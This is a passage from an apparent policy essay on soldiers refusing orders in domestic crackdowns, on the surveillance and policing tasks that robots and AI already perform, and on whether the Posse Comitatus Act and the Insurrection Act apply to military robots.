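General Xu Qinxian commanded the Chinese army's elite 38th Group Army when student protesters occupied Tiananmen Square in 1989. On 18 May he refused a spoken order to lead his troops into Beijing. A court-martial later sentenced him to five years in prison.

Xu's refusal did not save the protesters. Crowds blocked the first columns of troops, which pulled back to the outskirts. The leadership then gathered units from several parts of the country and put another officer in charge of Xu's army, the 38th. On the night of 3 June, the 38th and other units shot their way into the city. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to a few thousand.

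Substitution means replacing unwilling units or officers with willing ones. Jefferson did this in 1808 when he replaced Vermont's reluctant militiamen with regular soldiers, who had fewer ties to the area.

Replacing those who refuse takes time. China's leaders had more than two weeks between Xu's refusal and the assault, and no court or legislature could end the crisis in the meantime. Yoon had about two and a half hours. Replacement is also easier if each refusal stays secret, because the next commander does not know that anyone else has objected. A government seldom needs many willing people. The political scientists Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel examined the careers of more than 4,000 Argentine army officers in a 2020 article. Those who had done poorly at the military academy were more likely to join Battalion 601, an intelligence unit at the centre of the dictatorship's repression.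 Scharpf and Gläßel argue that officers with stalled careers saw work that others avoided as a way to advance.

### Kent State

Refusal offers no protection when soldiers do harm that nobody planned. On 4 May 1970, Ohio National Guard soldiers confronted students protesting the Vietnam War at Kent State University. Many of the soldiers were short of sleep after guarding a truckers' strike, and they carried loaded rifles. More than two dozen soldiers fired over 60 shots in about 13 seconds, killing four students and wounding nine.

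Several soldiers said they had feared for their lives, though all four of the dead had been about 80 metres away or farther. A presidential commission called the shooting "unnecessary, unwarranted, and inexcusable". People still dispute whether somebody gave an order to fire. But there is no good evidence of a plan to kill students, and if the soldiers fired out of fear, a conscientious soldier had no order to refuse. Better training, or leaving the rifles unloaded, would have protected the students more than a stronger duty to disobey.

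### What the statistics show

The best-known numbers come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

They counted security forces as defecting only if the forces systematically failed to carry out the government's orders on a large scale, so individual desertions did not qualify. By that definition, Xu's refusal alone would not count, and it is debatable whether the soldiers who ate noodles in Seoul would. Nonviolent campaigns were about 46 times more likely to succeed if the security forces defected. A multiple that large makes sense only as a ratio of odds, which means defection would raise a campaign's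 chance of success from one in three to about 96%.

The true effect of defection is probably much smaller. Soldiers tend to desert governments that already look likely to fall, so a campaign's approaching victory may cause the defection. Very large protests can also cause both defection and victory. Researchers who know that a government fell may be quicker to see a "systematic breakdown" in its army. The campaigns in the data are also mass movements with sweeping aims, so they are a poor guide to what would happen in a city whose residents only want a few hundred soldiers to leave.

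The odds of success also change over time. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that only about a third of the nonviolent campaigns of the previous decade had succeeded, which suggests that governments have become better at surviving them.

### Why some troops defect

Later research has tried to explain why some armies refuse to repress protesters and others obey, and shared identity is part of the answer. The sociologist Sharon Nepstad compared three Arab uprisings of 2011 in a 2013 article. Bahrain's security forces were mostly Sunni Muslims, many of them recruited abroad, and they stayed loyal against mainly Shia protesters. Egypt's army, drawn from the same population as the crowds, declined to crush them. In Syria, many Sunni soldiers deserted, while most officers from the president's Alawite minority stayed.

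Conscription may work in a similar way, since conscripts come from the general population and have no military career to lose. But it does not guarantee restraint, as China's army included many conscripts when it suppressed the 1989 protests. Restraint does not require conscription either. Chun In-bum, a retired South Korean special forces commander, told NPR that the soldiers in Seoul were all professionals and described them as "democratically trained citizen soldiers, not zombies". The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders* reports the view that younger soldiers are more willing to judge an order for themselves. The 1st Airborne Brigade played a central part in a military takeover in 1979 and 1980, and was also sent to the Assembly in 2024. Its men in 2024 had grown up in a democracy, which is a plausible reason why they acted differently,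 though the events of one night cannot prove it.

When deciding whether to obey, soldiers also consider what other soldiers will do. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect everyone else to join, because they want to avoid both a civil war within the army and a trial for backing the loser. This helps explain why armies can seem united for weeks and then change sides in an afternoon. A public refusal therefore has more effect than a private one, because it changes what other soldiers expect.

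Soldiers also weigh whether the government is likely to survive, because they may go to prison for refusing one that does, as Xu did, or for obeying one that falls, as Kwak did.

### American troops since 2025

No unit is known to have refused to deploy to Los Angeles in 2025, but most of the members of the force whom Shawn Hubler of *The New York Times* interviewed that July had doubts about the mission. Her sources said that at least 105 soldiers had sought counselling from behavioural health officers. Of 72 soldiers whose enlistments were due to expire during the deployment, two had left and 55 had indicated that they would not extend. These numbers are small for a force of about 4,000, and some soldiers may have objected to the boredom, the poor living conditions or the time away from their jobs rather than to the legality of their orders.

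In September 2025, *The Washington Post* described an internal National Guard assessment of the deployment in Washington, D.C. The assessment found that some members of the public saw the deployment as spreading fear, and that some troops and veterans felt ashamed of it. It drew on social media posts, so it reflects only people who chose to comment. In Illinois that autumn, two Guard members who were also running for office said publicly that they would refuse to deploy against people in their own state. The courts blocked the deployment before either had to act on that statement.

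Angeloni and Tremitiere quote a November 2025 warning from former service secretaries and retired generals and admirals that domestic deployments, "once extraordinary, have become increasingly routine". This could make soldiers less likely to refuse, because a soldier on a third such mission has less reason to see the order as unusual.

Hubler also reported that the Guard had moved at least one company commander and one battalion commander to other work after they objected to the Los Angeles mission. Reassignment spared them a court-martial and let the mission continue under officers who had not objected. The effect is similar when soldiers decline to re-enlist, because the people most likely to refuse the next order will have left.

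## Which security tasks at home do robots and AI already perform?

A government that cannot rely on its soldiers could try to give some of their work to machines. As of late 2026, drones, cameras and software do much of the surveillance in some cities and along the US border, and a few robots patrol, but people still make the arrests. Police have used robots to gas people and once to kill someone, but in the known cases a person steered the robot and decided when to use force.

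| Task | Example | Operator | What people still decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Drones sent to emergency calls; border towers | City police; US Border Patrol | Which calls and alerts to act on | Routine |
| Patrolling | Traffic robots in Hangzhou | Chinese city police | Where the robots go, and any penalty | Trial |
| Identifying people | Live face recognition in London | Metropolitan Police | Whether to stop the person | Routine |
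| Assigning officers | Software that suggests patrol areas | US police departments | Whether to follow the suggestion | Routine in some cities |
| Blocking or detaining | A robot that pinned down a gunman in Texas | Local police | Every movement | Isolated cases |
| Using force on people | Tear gas dropped by drone in India | State police | When and where to release it | Rare |
| Disabling drones | Lasers near the Mexican border | US Army and border officers | Whether to fire | Early operational use |

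### Drones and border towers

Many American police departments now keep drones in docking stations on city rooftops and send them to emergency calls ahead of officers. Sterling Heights, Michigan, can launch one in as little as 20 seconds, and its drones have helped police find fleeing suspects (FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views*, 2026). Orlando's police flew theirs more than 900 times in about eight months of testing (Police1's *'Keep our community safe'*, 2026). Tucson announced a similar programme in early December and expects its drones to arrive within two or three minutes (FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls*, 2026).

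More than 1,000 police, fire and emergency agencies had federal permission to automate first-responder drone flights by February 2026, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). Some of these agencies have not started flying. An officer once had to fly each drone to the scene by hand. With this permission, software can fly the route while one operator supervises several aircraft. Adam Bry, who runs the drone maker Skydio, expects departments to expand without hiring an operator for every drone (Lawrence, 2026, *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*). His company would profit from that expansion, but the software already makes it possible.

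Federal agencies also watch crowds from the air. In June 2025, Customs and Border Protection flew unarmed Predator drones over the protests in Los Angeles, with crews controlling them from the ground.

The same agency has the largest automated surveillance system on American soil. It has about 830 towers along the borders and plans to have 2,300 by 2034, according to *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders* (Gullo, 2026). On the newer towers, software picks out people and vehicles in the video and alerts an agent, who decides whether to send someone.

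The towers work only if the software detects people and agents respond to its alerts. In April 2024, José Morales Bernal walked through the New Mexico desert within range of three towers. O'Donnell and Guo (2026) write in *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* that his crossing should have set off alerts and brought a human response. Their investigation for *MIT Technology Review* found that more than 1,050 people had died within range of such towers since 2015. Causes of these failures included broken equipment, detection errors and alerts that nobody acted on.

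More money will not necessarily fix the shortage of people to monitor border surveillance. Congress set aside $2.7 billion for border surveillance technology in 2025, but Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) reports that staffing has not kept up with the number of cameras and sensors. Texas tried to avoid this problem in 2006 by streaming border cameras online for volunteers to monitor, but they gradually lost interest.

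The Border Patrol is considering drones that would launch themselves when a tower or sensor raises an alert, then follow the people they detect. Procurement records from November 2026 set a goal of three minutes to take-off but do not show a decision to buy or deploy the drones, according to *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026).

### Robots on patrol

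The best documented police robots are in Hangzhou, in eastern China, where 15 of them have worked at busy intersections since 1 May 2026. They are 1.88 metres tall, wear a police cap and roll on four wheels. Their software detects cyclists without helmets and vehicles over the stop line, and a recorded voice asks the offender to correct the mistake. If someone ignores three reminders, the system sends a record to a police centre, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026). The robots carry no guns and cannot arrest anyone.

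SUPCON, which makes the Chinese traffic robots, says they move between preset positions without remote control, while police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. In the terms used for the Pentagon's weapons, a human is "on the loop". SUPCON also says the robots have cut some traffic offences by more than 40%, but Reuters could not verify this, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026).

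SUPCON also says the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. People's Daily, a state media outlet enthusiastic about the robots, reported 647.7 hours of service in roughly the first eight weeks, or about 46 minutes a day for each of the 15 robots. The two figures may measure different things, but they suggest the robots were not yet covering full shifts on most days.

Nearly 50 of these robots were operating in about eight Chinese cities by August. China shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year (闫, 2026, *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications*), so the police have only a tiny share of the country's robots. Other projects are also small or new. Two-legged robots patrolled preset routes at the Hangzhou Marathon in November (Zhang, 2026, *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*). The manufacturer UBTech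 has supplied humanoids to a crossing on the Vietnamese border under a contract worth nearly $40 million, which Wojciechowska (2026, *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych*) describes as a commercial test.

American police mostly use robots for dangerous jobs rather than regular patrols. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada had Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. An officer usually steers it with a tablet, while its software keeps it upright and avoids obstacles. Sending the robot in first can keep officers out of danger. In March 2024 a man barricaded in a house on Cape Cod shot a Spot that the Massachusetts State Police had sent in ahead of officers.

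In September 2023, New York began testing a patrol robot, the wheeled K5 made by Knightscope, in the Times Square subway station. The robot could not climb stairs, and police officers accompanied it. The city withdrew it after a few months.

### Identifying people and assigning officers

Face recognition is much more established than robotic patrol. London's Metropolitan Police parks camera vans on busy streets and compares passers-by with a watchlist. When the software reports a match, an officer looks at the two faces and decides whether to stop the person. US immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since 2025 to scan people's faces and look up their identities.

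A private operator can also run the cameras and alert the police. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that Project NOLA, a nonprofit with a large camera network in New Orleans, had sent automatic alerts to officers' phones when its software recognised someone on a watchlist. The city's police chief had paused the alerts that April over doubts that they complied with a local ordinance.

An officer makes the stop in all these systems, but that does not guarantee a careful decision. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo with video of a shoplifter. People made every decision after the match, but nobody caught the mistake before the arrest.

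Police have used software to assign officers for longer, with less success. For years, Los Angeles police used a program called PredPol to predict which small areas would have crime, and officers patrolled those areas when they had time. The department dropped it in 2020. *The Markup*, a news site, later checked 23,631 predictions by the same company's software for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that less than half a percent matched a reported crime.

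Some American police departments still use software to suggest where patrols should go. A sergeant can overrule the suggestion, and the software does not direct officers to detain particular people. These programs are therefore a limited kind of AI-directed force, with much less control than the system imagined earlier, which orders a soldier to seize the woman in the grey coat.

### Detaining people and using force

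No police force is known to use robots that decide to detain people. In the closest cases, a person controls the robot remotely. In September 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, sent a tracked robot to a motel where an armed man had barricaded himself. The robot released tear gas into his room. When he climbed out, its operator drove it onto him, and it held him down until officers took over.

In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana also used drones against a crowd, dropping tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi. This is a more relevant precedent for protest policing than an armed standoff, because not everyone in the crowd had made threats. The drones let police reach further into the crowd, but officers still chose where to drop the gas.

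The first known killing by an American police robot took place in Dallas in the early hours of 8 July 2016. A gunman had shot five officers dead and was hiding in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him and detonated the explosive. Officers made the plan, steered the robot by remote control and set off the bomb themselves, though people often cite the case as the start of robotic policing.

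On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy that allowed police to kill with a robot in extreme circumstances. The board voted on the policy because a California law requires local governments to approve how police use military equipment. Police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might use explosives to stop a violent suspect. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later and sent the question back to a committee. The dispute was about robots under human control, and neither vote would have allowed a robot to choose a target autonomously.

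Companies advertise more capabilities for security robots than police have been documented using. The Chinese company Rotunbot, for instance, has promoted a spherical police robot that can carry a net launcher and tear gas. Videos from 2024 showed it rolling alongside officers in Wenzhou, but they are not evidence that police rely on it to catch people.

Military counter-drone systems are already in operational use inside the United States, and their early record is poor. In February 2026, border officers near El Paso used an anti-drone laser on loan from the Pentagon, and aviation officials briefly closed the airspace over the city. Press reports said one target was probably a party balloon. Later that month, according to members of Congress, the military used a laser to bring down a Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The El Paso laser was reportedly LOCUST, which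 *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) had listed as only demonstrated, based on public information up to 2024. People were involved in both decisions to fire, but this did not prevent the misidentifications.

### What current robots can physically do

Robots are quickly becoming less clumsy, which weakens what was long a good reason not to expect them to replace guards. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, then attempted the task in ten new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

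The results varied greatly by task. Every model could walk the robot to a destination without disturbing a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra played a toy piano perfectly. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real robots are improving too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time on 16 tasks with a physical two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates that relative performance across robot-control benchmarks rose more than ninefold in three months, but notes that robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Within a year, robots may well manage some tasks they cannot do now, such as loading a dishwasher.

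These tests still reveal little about policing. Artificial Analysis chose household and light industrial tasks, and none of the ten involves a crowd. Unlike a robot handling dishes, an officer making an arrest may face someone who runs away, fights back or hides a knife. The officer has to restrain that person without cutting off their breathing, while watching everyone nearby. Delays also matter more during an arrest. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, reports that language models take a long time between commands and may be less reliable than conventional robot controllers, although its author expects both problems to be solvable.

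The simulated rooms also had no weather. Strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can impair SUPCON's cameras and radar, though the company claims that its robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy. The maker of the marathon robots says its machine can withstand heavy rain and work at temperatures from -20°C to 55°C, but this does not show that it will correctly recognise what people are doing in those conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI systems can fail suddenly when conditions differ from their training data, even in ways a person would consider trivial. A riot at night, with smoke and people in masks, would differ greatly from a test kitchen.

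### The people behind one robotic patrol

A robot on patrol depends on people whom the public does not see.

| Job | Work | Usual employer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watches the video, answers alerts and takes over when the robot gets stuck | Police, army or contractor |
| Commander | Decides where the robot goes and what it may do | Police or army |
| Maintainer | Cleans sensors, replaces batteries and repairs damage | Police, army or contractor |
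| Trainer or data labeller | Demonstrates tasks and marks errors in recordings | Supplier |
| Supplier's engineers | Provide parts, software updates and network services | Supplier |
| Response officer | Stops, searches or arrests people | Police |

Training robots can take more work than people expect. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says a person may steer a robot through the same task hundreds of times before it can do the task alone. The team behind the Hangzhou robots collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data at 28 intersections. But one trained model can run on many robots, so the training work does not grow in proportion to the size of the fleet.

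Keeping one guard at a post day and night takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each guard works perhaps 35 of them after leave and training. Twenty posts therefore need about 100 guards. Replacing those guards with 20 robots would save no staff if each robot needed its own operator at all times, because that would take about 100 operators.

If one operator can watch five robots, 20 operators are enough. The force might also need five commanders so that one is always on duty, five maintainers, and 20 officers so that a team of four is always ready to make arrests. That comes to about 50 people, not counting the supplier's staff. If one operator could watch all 20 robots, the total would fall to about 35. These ratios are assumptions. A protest that needed many arrests at once would quickly overwhelm a team of four. The robots could plausibly halve the staff needed for quiet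 guard duty, but they would reduce staffing far less when a crowd refused to move.

No country has a force that could police a city without people. During Shanghai's 2022 lockdown, drones flew over apartment blocks and broadcast orders to stay inside, and a robot dog walked the streets with a loudspeaker on its back. But the city still needed police, health workers and neighbourhood volunteers to guard the gates, test millions of residents and move infected people into quarantine centres. Better robots could take over some of those jobs, which would leave fewer people who could refuse an order.

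## Does the Posse Comitatus Act reach a robot?

No court has ruled on whether the Posse Comitatus Act applies to a machine. Congress passed it in 1878, when using the army against a crowd meant sending soldiers. The Act probably covers a robot that the Army itself uses to control people. It is much less likely to cover the same robot on loan to a civilian agency, and it doesn't cover a similar robot that the agency bought itself.

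### "Any part of the Army"

The Act makes it a crime to willfully use "any part of" the Army or the other services it names to execute the laws. *Notes on the Posse Comitatus Act* (Zdatny, 2026) sets out the current wording for Vermont's legislators. The person who uses the force commits the offense, so it doesn't matter that a robot cannot commit a crime. If a colonel sends a robot to clear a street, the question is whether she has used part of the Army.

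In ordinary speech, someone who uses an Army robot to enforce the law has used part of the Army. The robot belongs to an Army unit, soldiers maintain it, and it goes where officers send it. The Congressional Research Service goes further, suggesting that, in the abstract, military weapons and equipment are "part of the Army and Air Force" even after civilian police have taken them over. The Act also forbids using the Army "as a posse comitatus or otherwise", and the words "or otherwise" suggest that Congress wanted the rule to apply whatever form the help took.

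But a posse comitatus is a group of people, and the lawmakers of 1878 were complaining about troops. Courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The colonel could argue that Congress made it a crime to use soldiers, and that she didn't send any out.

### Wounded Knee and borrowed equipment

Her best precedents come from Wounded Knee, a village on the Pine Ridge Reservation in South Dakota. On 27 February 1973, at least 100 people looted the trading post and began an occupation in the name of the American Indian Movement. FBI agents and US marshals surrounded the village with roadblocks. The Army lent them equipment, Army officers watched and gave advice, the Air Force took aerial photographs, and Nebraska National Guard members maintained vehicles.

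Prosecutors later charged several people with obstructing officers who were "lawfully engaged" in their duties. The defendants argued that the officers had not been acting lawfully because the military's help had violated the Posse Comitatus Act. In *United States v. Jaramillo* (1974), Judge Urbom tried two men accused of attempting to enter the village. He held that lending equipment did not by itself violate the Act, but he acquitted the men because he had a reasonable doubt about the part military personnel had played.

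The following year, Bogue (1975) drew a sharper line in *United States v. Red Feather*, holding that the Act forbids the "direct active use" of troops, even a single soldier, but not the use of military equipment of any kind. Bogue pointed out that nobody in the 1878 debates had mentioned equipment, and that a 1932 statute lets federal departments order supplies from each other. He also argued that a small town hit by a tornado may need to borrow Army vehicles, and that it would make no sense to release looters because the police had arrived in one.

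These are good reasons for letting police borrow a truck, but they are weaker for a robot, because a truck does nothing until somebody drives it. At Wounded Knee the marshals and FBI agents used the equipment themselves, so Bogue could separate the equipment from the people who made the decisions. A robot that picks out a man and blocks his way is equipment that also makes decisions. Bogue's list of active law enforcement includes pursuing an escaped prisoner and searching an area for a suspect, both of which a robot could do.

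In *Wrynn v. United States* (1961), which Bogue cites, a federal court in New York found that an Air Force helicopter and its crew had violated the Act by joining the search for an escaped civilian prisoner. If the Air Force had sent a drone that flew itself, it would have done the same job for the same police, but on Bogue's reading the search might have been lawful simply because nobody was on board.

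Under a more sensible reading, whether the Act applies would depend on who commands the equipment. If civilian officers control it, they have borrowed a tool, and the Wounded Knee rulings apply. If the Army decides where it goes and what it does, the Army is enforcing the law, whether or not a soldier is inside. This reading fits the Act's text and the facts of the old cases, but no court has adopted it.

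One existing test suggests that the Act would reach a robot. In *United States v. M Red Feather* (1976), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers South Dakota, reviewed the rival standards and upheld a ruling that applied a test of whether citizens had become subject to regulation, prohibition or compulsion "imposed by military authority". A protester who obeys an Army robot's order to leave is responding to military authority as much as one who obeys a sergeant.

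In an August 2026 memo on border arrests, the Justice Department revived a narrower reading of the Act from a 1978 letter, under which the Act prevents coercion by "persons subject to military discipline". A robot is not a person and cannot be court-martialed. Mirasola (2026), in *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act*, objects that the memo omits the tests courts developed and so makes the legal standard look far less strict than it is. The memo concerned soldiers, but if courts accepted its formula as the whole rule, the government could readily argue that robots fall outside the Act.

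### What Congress lets the military lend

The Wounded Knee rulings disagreed about whether soldiers could maintain the equipment they had lent. Congress settled that, among other questions, in 1981, in what is now chapter 15 of Title 10, sections 271 to 284. By then Congress was mainly concerned with drugs. Mirasola says the Pentagon was reluctant to help, and in 1985 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called using the military against drugs "pretty absurd", but Congress kept adding to the chapter.

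| Section | What it provides | What it could mean for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 271 | The military may share information from its ordinary training and operations | Police receive the robot's video |
| 272 | The military may lend equipment and facilities | Police borrow the robot |
| 273 | The military may train police and give expert advice | Soldiers teach officers to use it |
| 274 | Military personnel may maintain equipment and, for limited purposes, operate it | A soldier steers it on a surveillance task |
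| 275 | The defense secretary must issue rules that keep service members out of searches, seizures and arrests | The soldier may not use it to hold someone |
| 284 | The military may give wider help against drugs and transnational organized crime, including reconnaissance | It patrols a smuggling route |

The help must not weaken the country's military readiness, and the police normally have to pay for it.

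Section 275 is the most important of these limits. Under the U.S. Code's *Restriction on direct participation by military personnel*, no help under the chapter, not even a loan of equipment, may include "direct participation by a member" of the four older services when police search, seize or arrest somebody or do anything similar, unless another law allows it. (Congress has never added the Space Force to this section, although the Posse Comitatus Act now covers it.)

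A robot is not a member of the armed forces. Elsewhere, Title 10 defines an enlisted member as "a person in an enlisted grade" and a warrant officer as a person who holds a warrant. Section 275 therefore applies to a robot only through the people who work with it, and the result depends on what they do.

A soldier who steers a borrowed robot into a man and pins him to a wall has taken a direct part in a seizure, even from a control room in another state. A government lawyer might reply that the soldier never met the man. In 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Office of Legal Counsel decided that soldiers could scan private property from the air with infrared sensors. It reasoned that a "search" under section 275 involves, at most, physical contact with civilians or their property, because Congress mainly wanted to prevent "direct confrontation between military personnel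 and civilians". That reasoning would help a soldier who uses the robot to scan a crowd, but it is unconvincing when the soldier uses it to pin someone down, because the machine then makes physical contact on the soldier's behalf.

If the soldier only supervises and the robot chooses whom to stop, her participation is harder to call direct. In 2021 the Office of Legal Counsel approved a plan for soldiers to watch screens at border crossings, where civilian systems read number plates automatically and displayed an alert if something looked wrong. The Office treated watching the screens as operating equipment. But under that plan, border officers would have dealt with the driver after an alert, whereas the supervised robot would carry out the stop itself.

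Section 275 does not apply if no soldier is involved. The loan could still be unlawful for some purposes, because the Posse Comitatus Act requires express authorization. Writing about a different statute, Mirasola argues that a law cannot clearly authorize an activity it doesn't mention. The same argument works here, since chapter 15 lets the military lend equipment but doesn't mention equipment that makes arrests. But this argument matters only if the Posse Comitatus Act covers machines. A court that followed Bogue on the Act and read section 275 literally would conclude that neither applies to a self-directed robot on loan to the police.

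### Five deployments

A four-legged robot with a camera, a loudspeaker and an irritant spray can follow people, order them to leave and block their path.

| Deployment | Does the Act apply? | What could change the answer | State of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Army uses it to patrol a protest | Probably, if it orders or blocks people | The Insurrection Act, a military purpose, or a robot that only films | Arguable |
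| The Army lends it to immigration police | Probably not, if their officers control it | Soldiers steer it, or the Army keeps choosing its tasks | Settled for ordinary equipment, untested for a robot that chooses its own actions |
| A contractor runs one for Homeland Security | No | The Army takes command or supplies the operators | Settled |
| A governor's National Guard uses several | No | Federalization | Settled for Guard members, and very likely the same for their robots |
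| An Army AI system assigns tasks to civilian police | Perhaps, if police have to follow it | Police run the software themselves or are free to ignore it | Untested |

**The Army's own patrol.** The strongest argument for applying the Act here is that soldiers planned the mission, brought the robot to the protest and switched it on. A court wouldn't have to treat the robot as a soldier. A soldier who fires tear gas from a launcher is responsible for firing it, and a unit that clears a street with a robot is in much the same position. So even Bogue's rule about personnel probably covers the patrol.

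The government would have a better defence if the robot only watched. Bogue classed aerial photography as passive help, and Nunn notes that the Pentagon's guidelines exempt troops who operate surveillance aircraft and drones in support of police. But the same guidelines forbid soldiers from surveilling individuals, so filming a whole square would be legally safer than following one woman home from it. Using many robots could also weaken the defence. Judge Breyer held in the Los Angeles case that repeated shows of force can be unlawful even if the soldiers mostly wait in their vehicles, and a line of 50 silent robots could have a similar effect on a crowd.

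Lending the robot to immigration police is the use that chapter 15 most clearly permits. Border officers have already fired a borrowed Pentagon laser near El Paso. If an immigration officer steers the robot, its legal position is close to that of the vehicles marshals used at Wounded Knee.

The loan of a robot becomes legally doubtful if the Army keeps control of it. The robot might run on an Army network, take its patrol routes from an Army headquarters and receive new software every week. Immigration police would then have the robot in their van but not fully control it. A court could find that the Army's role pervaded their work, the standard that the Ninth Circuit applied to naval investigators in *Dreyer*. Bogue would probably reply that maintaining lent equipment is passive. Software updates are a kind of maintenance, but one that changes whom the robot stops is more like an order.

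The Act doesn't apply to a robot that a contractor operates for the Department of Homeland Security, because the department is civilian and the company isn't part of any armed service. This is true even if the robot is identical to the Army's and the same firm built both. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's own rules cover contractors who support the Pentagon, but not those who work for somebody else. A government could therefore avoid the Act by buying the robots through a civilian agency, without having to dispute what "part of the Army" means.

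The Posse Comitatus Act does not bind National Guard members under state command, but the federal government pays for most of their equipment and keeps ownership of what it issues. If federal ownership alone made equipment part of the Army, governors might be breaking the law whenever their Guard used a federal truck to help police. No court has suggested this, which is a good reason to reject the broadest reading of the Act and look instead at who gives the orders. Once the president federalizes the Guard, its robots are in the same legal position as the Army's.

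**An Army system that directs police.** An Army headquarters uses the system to combine camera feeds and tell city police whom to stop, and the officers make the stops and arrests. Section 273 allows expert advice, and Bogue treated advice on tactics as passive, so the system would be fairly safe under the Act if it made suggestions that a police sergeant could reject.

The legal position changes if police officers must follow the system's instructions. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2021 opinion explains that the courts' test of whether the military pervades police work is meant to stop the military from "indirectly taking the lead", even where it doesn't deal with civilians directly. *Dreyer* is the closest precedent, since the naval investigators there broke the rule just by searching for offenders among computers across Washington state. An Army system that chose a city's suspects would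 take the lead more completely than those investigators did. It would also reverse the arrangement that worried Congress in 1878, when marshals gave orders to soldiers. A defendant could object that the Act punishes using the Army, while here the Army is using the police. That objection probably fails, because the official who ordered the system into service would still have used the Army to execute the laws.

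### Robots under the Insurrection Act

A president who validly invokes the Insurrection Act may use "the armed forces". Throughout Title 10, that term means the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and Coast Guard, according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. The definition lists organizations rather than people, and no one thinks a president needs separate permission for each vehicle the Army brings. Robots deployed with a unit would almost certainly count as part of the armed forces too.

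An almost entirely robotic force is a harder case, but the wording still favours the president, because an Army unit with three technicians and 200 machines is part of the Army. A challenger could argue that Congress assumed soldiers would do this work, and trusted presidents with such a broad power partly because soldiers would exercise judgement. That is a reasonable historical argument, but it has little support in the text.

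The government would have trouble arguing that robots belong to the Army when a president invokes the Insurrection Act but not when somebody sues under the Posse Comitatus Act. It tried a similar argument about guarding federal property in *Trump v. Illinois*, and five justices pointed out the inconsistency. The wording leaves some room for the argument, since the definition applies only to Title 10 and the Posse Comitatus Act is in Title 18.

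### Who has the required intent?

The Posse Comitatus Act punishes only willful use, so a prosecutor must identify someone who meant to use the Army to execute the laws. A court would not recognise intent in the robot itself. An engineer who built it years earlier probably didn't intend this use, and the private who charged its batteries didn't choose the mission. That leaves whoever ordered the deployment, which matches the Office of Legal Counsel's view of who counts as the user.

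An order to clear the street would show what the colonel wanted, though she could still say that lawyers had told her it was legal. She has another defence if the robot acts on its own. Suppose she orders it to guard an Army truck, and it follows a protester for two blocks and holds him against a fence. She did not order an arrest, so the software's unexpected decision would not show that she deliberately disregarded the law. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court is unlikely to convict for anything less.

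The defence weakens with repetition. If the robot detained people on Monday and the colonel sent it out unchanged on Tuesday, a jury could infer that she accepted the result. Commanders can raise the same defence when a soldier acts without orders, but the soldier can then be tried for assault, while with a robot there may be nobody to prosecute.

An injunction might avoid this problem. Breyer did not require proof of criminal intent when he ruled against the Los Angeles deployment, so a judge who followed him could stop a robot patrol without first deciding who was at fault.

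### Searches and force

The Constitution applies to all five deployments, including those that the Posse Comitatus Act does not cover. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by any part of the government, even when officials act through a machine or a contractor.

A robot can seize someone without an officer nearby. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police parked a large truck across a road, and a fleeing driver crashed into it and died. The Supreme Court held that the police had seized him because they stopped him with something they had put there for that purpose. A robot that blocks a person's escape by design fits that description.

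Using a sensor can also be a search. The Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that police need a warrant to scan a home with a thermal imager, even from the street. A soldier who scanned a home with a robot's infrared camera without a warrant might therefore violate the Fourth Amendment without violating section 275, as the Office of Legal Counsel read it in 1991.

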